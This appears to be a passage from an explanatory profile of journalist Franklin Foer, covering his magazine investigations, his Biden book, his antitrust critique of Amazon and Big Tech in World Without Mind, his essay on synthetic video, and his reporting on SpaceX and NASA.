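Foer's magazine investigations rest on firmer evidence. In The Atlantic's March 2018 issue, he told the life story of Paul Manafort, who had run Trump's campaign for part of 2016. He used interviews, court filings and text messages stolen from the phone of one of Manafort's daughters. In Foer's account, Manafort helped invent Washington's modern lobbying business in the 1980s, then earned a fortune advising Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's pro-Russian president, and was short of money when he offered to work for Trump without pay. In August 2018, a jury convicted Manafort of tax and bank fraud. Trump pardoned him in 2020.

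For the September 2018 issue, Foer wrote about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. He began with Mauritanians in Columbus, Ohio, who had lived there for years with the government's knowledge and now feared deportation. He argued that ICE already had the money, the detention system and many officers who resented the limits Barack Obama had put on them, so Trump did not need to remake the agency and instead removed those limits.

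"The Inevitable Indictment of Donald Trump", from October 2022, predicted that Attorney General Merrick Garland would prosecute Trump. Foer had interviewed Garland and his friends and former clerks, and concluded that Garland, though very cautious, was so devoted to the rules that he would have no honorable way to avoid it. A month later Garland handed the investigations to a special counsel, Jack Smith, who obtained two federal indictments of Trump in 2023. Foer was right about the charges, but his reading of Garland is harder to test because Smith took over before anyone had decided whether to bring them. Neither case reached trial, because a judge dismissed one in 2024 and Smith dropped the other after Trump won that year's election.

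### The Last Politician

Foer first planned a short book about Joe Biden's first hundred days as president. *The Last Politician* (2023) instead covers about two years, from the inauguration to the 2022 midterm elections. It draws on nearly 300 interviews, many with officials he does not name. This method gave him detailed scenes from inside the White House, but it favored the people who talked to him, and readers cannot easily check their versions.

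Foer at first shared the condescension toward Biden common in Washington, where many people considered him long-winded and prone to gaffes. He came to respect Biden's skill at an unfashionable craft, which he describes as flattering, bargaining, waiting and letting other people take credit. The book's title refers to that craft. Foer credits Biden with getting large spending bills through a narrowly divided Congress and rallying allies behind Ukraine. He is much more critical of the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and The Atlantic ran his account of it as an excerpt.

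Many news reports about the book focused on a few passages about Biden's age. Foer wrote that Biden had few public events before ten in the morning and sometimes admitted to friends that he was tired. These details were a small part of a largely admiring portrait, but they looked more important after Biden's disastrous debate against Trump on June 27, 2024. Foer responded with an article titled "Someone Needs to Take Biden's Keys", and Biden left the race on July 21. Biden misjudged his own ability to run again, which makes it harder to maintain the book's larger claim that he had unusually good political judgment, though it doesn't affect the account of how he passed laws.

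Foer wrote about the administration again that September in "The War That Would Not End", which reconstructs its Middle East diplomacy after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. As before, he relied on senior officials for accounts of private meetings, but this time their patience and bargaining repeatedly failed to end the war in Gaza.

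## How did technology become one of his main subjects, and what does he argue?

Foer published his first big attack on a technology company two months before he left The New Republic. It was about Amazon and the book trade, and drew on ideas about monopoly he had learned from his father. His later break with Chris Hughes turned him against Facebook as well.

### An antitrust lawyer's son

Foer's father, Albert, practiced antitrust law and owned a small chain of stores. Foer called this a "weird combination" on Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's interview program. Albert also founded the American Antitrust Institute, which argues for tougher enforcement. In Washingtonian's *Franklin Foer Wants to Brake the Internet*, Foer said he was sure he had turned to the subject to please his father, though his father might find some of his arguments "a little flamethrowing".

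Foer began writing about technology because of a contract dispute between Amazon and Hachette, a large publisher that had released one of his books. In 2014 Amazon was renegotiating the terms on which it sold Hachette's e-books. Foer was active in the Authors Guild, a writers' organization. He recalled in The Art of Manliness' *Podcast #372* that when a publisher resisted, Amazon would remove the buy button from that publisher's books or direct readers elsewhere.

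Foer has given the causes in different orders. Asked on that podcast why he wrote *World Without Mind*, he began with the trauma of losing his job and his wish to put his anger to use, then said that Amazon had been his "initial impetus". In The Verge's *Franklin Foer on how Silicon Valley is threatening our humanity* he named the Hachette fight first and the break with Hughes second, and he gave Kalb (2017) the same two origins. His criticism began before he lost his job, since the cover story came out while he was still editor.

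But the cover story also shows how much he later changed his mind about Facebook. He also called Google and Walmart monopolists but left Facebook out, and he conceded that people might well abandon a failing search engine or social media site, as they had abandoned AltaVista and Myspace. Three years later he was calling Google and Facebook the most powerful gatekeepers in history. The change probably came largely from his experience of chasing traffic for Hughes. He may also have been freer to write about Facebook once he no longer worked for Hughes, who had helped to found it.

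### The case against Amazon

In The New Republic's *Amazon Must Be Stopped*, Foer concedes that Amazon keeps prices low, which people don't expect of a monopolist. His case is mostly about how it treats its suppliers. According to a survey he cites, Amazon sold 67 percent of e-books and 41 percent of all new books, so publishers can hardly refuse its terms. It demanded that publishers contribute another 5 to 7 percent of their gross sales to a marketing fund, and charged extra for pre-order buttons and recommendations. The New York Times had reported that Amazon wanted to raise its share of each e-book's price from 30 to 50 percent, though Foer notes that it later publicly proposed 30 percent.

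Foer reasoned that publishers under this pressure would have to cut costs and would eventually cut advances, the money they pay writers before a book exists. No bank would lend to an author on such terms. Without advances, few people could afford to spend years on a book, and readers would end up with fewer and worse ones.

He also accused Amazon of destroying competitors. Amazon was prepared to lose $100 million in three months to undercut Diapers.com, an online baby supply shop, and then bought the weakened company.

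Foer blames a change in legal thinking for letting this happen. Louis Brandeis, the lawyer who led the campaign against monopolies before the First World War, wanted to protect small producers and did not mind if shoppers paid a little more. In the 1960s the activist Ralph Nader presented consumers as the chief victims of corporate greed. Conservative scholars, above all Robert Bork, then argued that consumer welfare was the only proper concern of antitrust. Under that test, a company that keeps prices low has little to fear from antitrust law. Foer wants judges and officials to consider again how a company's size affects producers and democracy. He argues that government pressure on AT&T, IBM and Microsoft made room for new inventions and firms.

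The article is much stronger on the problem than on the solution. Foer mentions two proposals, taking away Amazon's power to set prices and stopping it from using its site to punish suppliers, and dismisses both as "tentative jabs".

Kevin Drum enjoyed Foer's attack on Amazon but rejected its legal claim. In Mother Jones' *Amazon Must Be Stopped* (2014), he wrote that Amazon was nowhere near a monopolist in the market where Diapers.com competed. In Grogan's *Franklin Foer*, an interview for a booksellers' newsletter, Foer responded that he found it troubling that Amazon's defenders ignored its monopoly in bookselling. That answers Drum on e-books, but American courts rarely treat a 41 percent market share as a monopoly. Foer's real disagreement is with current law, and he says as much when he warns against getting lost in the rules on predatory pricing.

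The thriller writer Barry Eisler, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* (2014), asked why it would be bad if more people could afford novels by Salman Rushdie and Jennifer Egan, and compared Foer to those who must have objected to the printing press. Eisler is right that cheap books are good for readers, but he does not answer Foer's question of who would pay Rushdie and Egan while they write.

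### World Without Mind

Foer delivered the manuscript of *World Without Mind* around November 1, 2016, a week before Trump's election. He then revised it because he realized, as he told The Verge, that he had written a book about fake news. It came out in September 2017.

Foer begins his argument with the communes of 1960s California, whose members believed that living as one would make them better people. Early champions of the personal computer grew up alongside them and hoped that networks would have the same effect. But a network works best when everyone uses the same one, so Foer argues that the dream of connecting everybody leads toward monopoly once a company owns the network.

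Technology companies now control much of what people read. Google ranks information, Facebook filters the news and Amazon dominates the sale of books. Nobody can sort through everything online, so somebody has to choose, as newspaper editors and television programmers once did. In Salon's *Franklin Foer's "World Without Mind" describes how algorithms erode free will* (2017), Foer said that the new gatekeepers are more powerful partly because they are invisible. Newspaper readers knew that an editor had decided what was important. On the radio program On the Media, Brooke Gladstone told Foer about research which found that 60 percent of people did not know that an algorithm, a set of automatic rules, arranged their Facebook feed.

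Foer thinks these algorithms wear down independent judgment. The companies record what people read, buy and search for, and use those records to build what he calls a portrait of each user's mind. They use the portrait to predict what will keep that person clicking, and show it first. People still choose, but from a short list that a company has drawn up to suit its own business. When Facebook decided that video would make money, for example, its users started seeing more video. In *How Silicon Valley is erasing your individuality*, an essay for The Washington Post, Foer (2017) adds that the result is conformity, since every site that depends on Facebook and Google for traffic rushes to publish whatever is already popular there.

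His best-known example is Cecil, a lion that an American dentist killed in Zimbabwe in 2015. People shared the news in anger, and the platforms showed it to more people because it was getting a reaction. Editors saw that articles about Cecil did well and ordered their own, most of which brought in clicks but added nothing new, and soon Cecil was everywhere. Foer writes that Trump "began as Cecil the Lion", a sensational subject that editors could not leave alone because, as he told Keen in *Franklin Foer on the Existential Threat of Big Tech*, Trump was "traffic gold". This explains well why news sites wrote so much about Trump, but not why people voted for him. Foer went well beyond this argument when he told Washingtonian that Trump could not have won without the internet.

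### Automating thought

The book's title refers to a larger fear about machines taking over mental work. Foer says that earlier machines replaced muscle, while the new ones automate "mental exercises". He welcomes some of this, such as Google Maps replacing his sense of direction. But he argues that anyone who hands a mental task to a machine also hands it to the company that runs the machine for profit. In his example, a banker deciding on a loan used to read the file and perhaps meet the applicant, whereas now a clerk types in a few details and the system returns an answer.

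Foer expected artificial intelligence to take this much further. In 2017 the big companies were competing to build personal assistants, software that would wake people up and guide them through the day. Mark Zuckerberg compared such software to a butler. Foer saw the appeal of more free time, but feared that people would get stuck in habits of consumption they disliked and be less able to think their way out.

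He regarded Google as the most ambitious of the companies. Wu quotes his claim that co-founder Larry Page built it to achieve "AI complete", meaning machines that equal and eventually exceed human intelligence. Foer worried that people who believe they are on such a mission stop caring about the law, ethics and whatever they may be destroying. He was not worried about the singularity, the moment when, according to the Google engineer Ray Kurzweil, people will merge with machines smarter than themselves. He called it "a bit of sci-fi fantasy". He said this five years before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what he would say about today's systems.

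His subtitle, *The Existential Threat of Big Tech*, can mislead because writers on AI usually reserve "existential" for dangers that could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Foer told The Verge that he meant something less explosive: people who lose their privacy and free will, and merge with machines that companies control, will at some point cease to be recognizably human.

### Writers, publishers and remedies

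Foer argues that technology companies have already harmed writers and publishers. Google and Facebook made information free to readers, which lowered the price others could charge for it, and then used what they knew about those readers to win the advertising. Foer cited a figure that the two companies had captured 99 percent of the growth in digital advertising. Salon, using federal statistics, reported that American newspapers lost 25,090 reporting and editing jobs between 2005 and 2015, or 38 percent of the total, while digital-only publications added 7,170. Publications that depend on the platforms' traffic have to follow the platforms' decisions, so when Facebook favored video, newsrooms with no experience of video spent heavily on it. The Atlantic itself licensed its articles to OpenAI in May 2024.

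His main legal remedy is antitrust. A passage in the Washington Independent Review of Books' *World Without Mind* calls for the government to treat Facebook, Google and Amazon with the "same firm hand" it used on AT&T, IBM and Microsoft. In interviews he favored breaking up Google and Amazon, or at least keeping them out of new industries, and suggested separating Google's advertising business from its search engine. He also wants stronger protection for intellectual property and a federal Data Protection Authority. He told Kiger (2018) that he sees surveillance and monopoly as a single problem because the data a company collects helps it keep rivals out. He would not copy everything from Europe, and thinks its "right to be forgotten" conflicts with free speech.

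Foer's personal remedies are more modest. He wants publications to charge readers and readers to pay, and he recommends paper books, which no company can use to monitor people's thinking or interrupt them. He removed Facebook from his phone and silenced its notifications, but admitted that he sometimes still slept beside the phone and used Amazon more than he was proud of. He hopes for a movement in reading like the one in food. Americans loved TV dinners for decades before they understood what processed food was doing to them, and then some began to pay more for something better.

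### What reviewers objected to

Some reviewers thought Foer was writing out of a personal grievance. The Dublin Review of Books' *The Hive Mind* (2018) called the book "very interesting" but described it as revenge, and The Scholarly Kitchen's *Quick quiz Who said this?* (2017), though admiring, granted that he had an axe to grind. When Keen asked whether his time at The New Republic had colored his view, Foer answered "Of course!" and said that his argument flowed from experience. His openness answers the charge of bias, but one magazine that was losing money long before Facebook existed is still weak evidence about a whole industry. Job losses across the newspaper business are much stronger evidence for his argument.

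Others accused him of nostalgia. Paul Horwitz, a law professor and former journalist, shared his affection for the old newspapers but complained in Commonweal that Foer talks about the fate of democracy and then proposes to rescue a small elite of intellectuals, freelancers and "midlist novelists". Foer told Washingtonian that the press of the 1960s was undemocratic and at first supported the Vietnam War, yet produced "a much healthier democratic culture". He told The Verge that the answer to bad elites was better ones. He offers little evidence that the old gatekeepers created that healthier culture. His own magazine backed the invasion of Iraq before social media had any influence on what it published.

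The weakest part of the book is its claim about free will. Horwitz pointed out that people who stare at their phones all day are still making choices, and that Foer is too lenient on readers and journalists. Wu, who largely agreed with Foer, thought some readers would find him "a touch paranoid". Foer replies that the companies do not hide what they are doing. Facebook has let social scientists experiment on its users to see whether changes to the site could alter their moods or get them to vote, and it constantly tests what keeps people on the site. He also told Washingtonian that someone offered Snickers bars will not necessarily go looking for kale. These examples show that companies can tempt and nudge people, which is serious when they do it to billions at once, but not that anyone has lost the ability to decide. Foer himself weakens the stronger claim by saying that people can learn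 to use their phones in moderation, as most do with alcohol.

Horwitz also objected to a footnote in which Foer says he does not use "monopoly" in a technical sense and wants to revive it as political rhetoric. That is defensible in a manifesto, but it makes the book less useful to anyone who has to prove a case in court. The Millions' *Will the Internet Destroy Us All?* (2018) attacked Foer's practical advice, comparing paywalls to fighting climate change with horse-drawn carriages. The reviewer admitted that subscriptions worked for The New Yorker and The New York Times, but thought this depended on readers old enough to remember paying for news.

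By then Foer's views were no longer unusual. When he started the book, he said, people looked at him like "a hippie howling into the wind". After the 2016 election and the revelations about Russian propaganda on Facebook, a radio interviewer accused him of repeating conventional wisdom.

### Synthetic video

In the spring of 2018, Foer turned to synthetic video, which is made or altered with AI to show events that did not happen. His essay "The Era of Fake Video Begins", printed in The Atlantic as *Reality's End* (2018), opens with pornography in which software had put the faces of famous actresses on other women's bodies. He called it one of the cruelest forms of identity theft the internet had produced.

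Foer expected the technique to spread quickly. One programmer was already planning a version that would let anyone insert a former partner or coworker in a few simple steps, and laboratories were working on software to copy voices and facial expressions. He predicted that manipulated video would destroy people's faith in their "strongest remaining tether" to a common reality. BuzzFeed's *The Information Apocalypse Is Already Here, And Reality Is Losing* (2020) quoted that phrase two years later.

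He was right about the technology, since anyone can now produce realistic video, with voices, by typing a description. His prediction about shared reality is much harder to test, partly because he had already declared that reality lost. In 2017 he told Washingtonian that social media had brought about the disappearance of "any common accepted basis for fact", and he was talking about ordinary posts and articles. If people had stopped agreeing on facts before synthetic video was common, it is hard to tell how much more damage the videos have done.

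### From Amazon to SpaceX

Foer has also written at length about the men who own these companies. He profiled Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, for The Atlantic in 2019, and in the September 2025 issue he wrote about Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, under the headline "The Man Who Ate NASA". The article, which also circulated under the title *How NASA Engineered Its Own Decline* (Foer, 2025), describes how the agency that put people on the moon came to rely on someone else's rockets.

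He puts much of the blame on the government. During the Apollo program, NASA's engineers worked inside its contractors' factories and mastered the details. After Richard Nixon cut the budget, the agency deferred to those contractors and let them own the designs, and its officials gradually lost the knowledge they needed to push for anything new. By the 2000s NASA was desperate for an alternative to slow, expensive firms such as Boeing. In 2006 it awarded $278 million to SpaceX, which had not yet launched a rocket successfully, and a $1.6 billion contract later saved the company from collapse. Foer attributes that rescue to Barack Obama, but NASA awarded the contract in December 2008, before Obama took office.

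SpaceX then pulled away from its rivals. It started a satellite internet service, Starlink, which gave it a reason to launch constantly. Each launch produced data that helped make the next rocket cheaper and better, and the best engineers wanted to work where rockets were flying. In 2024 the company conducted 95 percent of American launches. That figure overstates the government's dependence, since a large share of those rockets carried SpaceX's own satellites, as Foer acknowledged in Fresh Air's *Has NASA ceded its mission to Elon Musk?* (2025).

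The more worrying evidence comes from Ukraine, whose army relied on Starlink. In September 2022 SpaceX refused to extend the service to Crimea, which blocked a planned attack on the Russian fleet. In 2025 Musk and Trump fell out, and Trump threatened SpaceX's contracts. Officials reviewed them and, Foer believes, concluded that they could not do without the company. He told Fresh Air that describing the government as at Musk's mercy was probably a little exaggerated, and a Space Force spokesperson told him that the Space Force uses several suppliers and is looking for more. But no other American company could take over the essential work soon.

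The reasoning is close to that of the Amazon article eleven years earlier. In both cases a company offered something better and cheaper, its customers gladly accepted, and by the time they noticed its power they had nowhere else to go. Foer writes that the money spent on SpaceX makes sense if efficiency is the highest goal of policy, and he criticizes Bork's version of antitrust for treating it as the highest goal. Breaking up the company is a less obvious remedy here, though, because it would not give NASA back the engineers and knowledge it lost. Foer does not explain how the government could rebuild that expertise. At the time, the Trump administration was proposing to cut NASA's budget by nearly a quarter and its workforce by a third, but to spend $1 billion on speeding up a mission to Mars, Musk's lifelong ambition.
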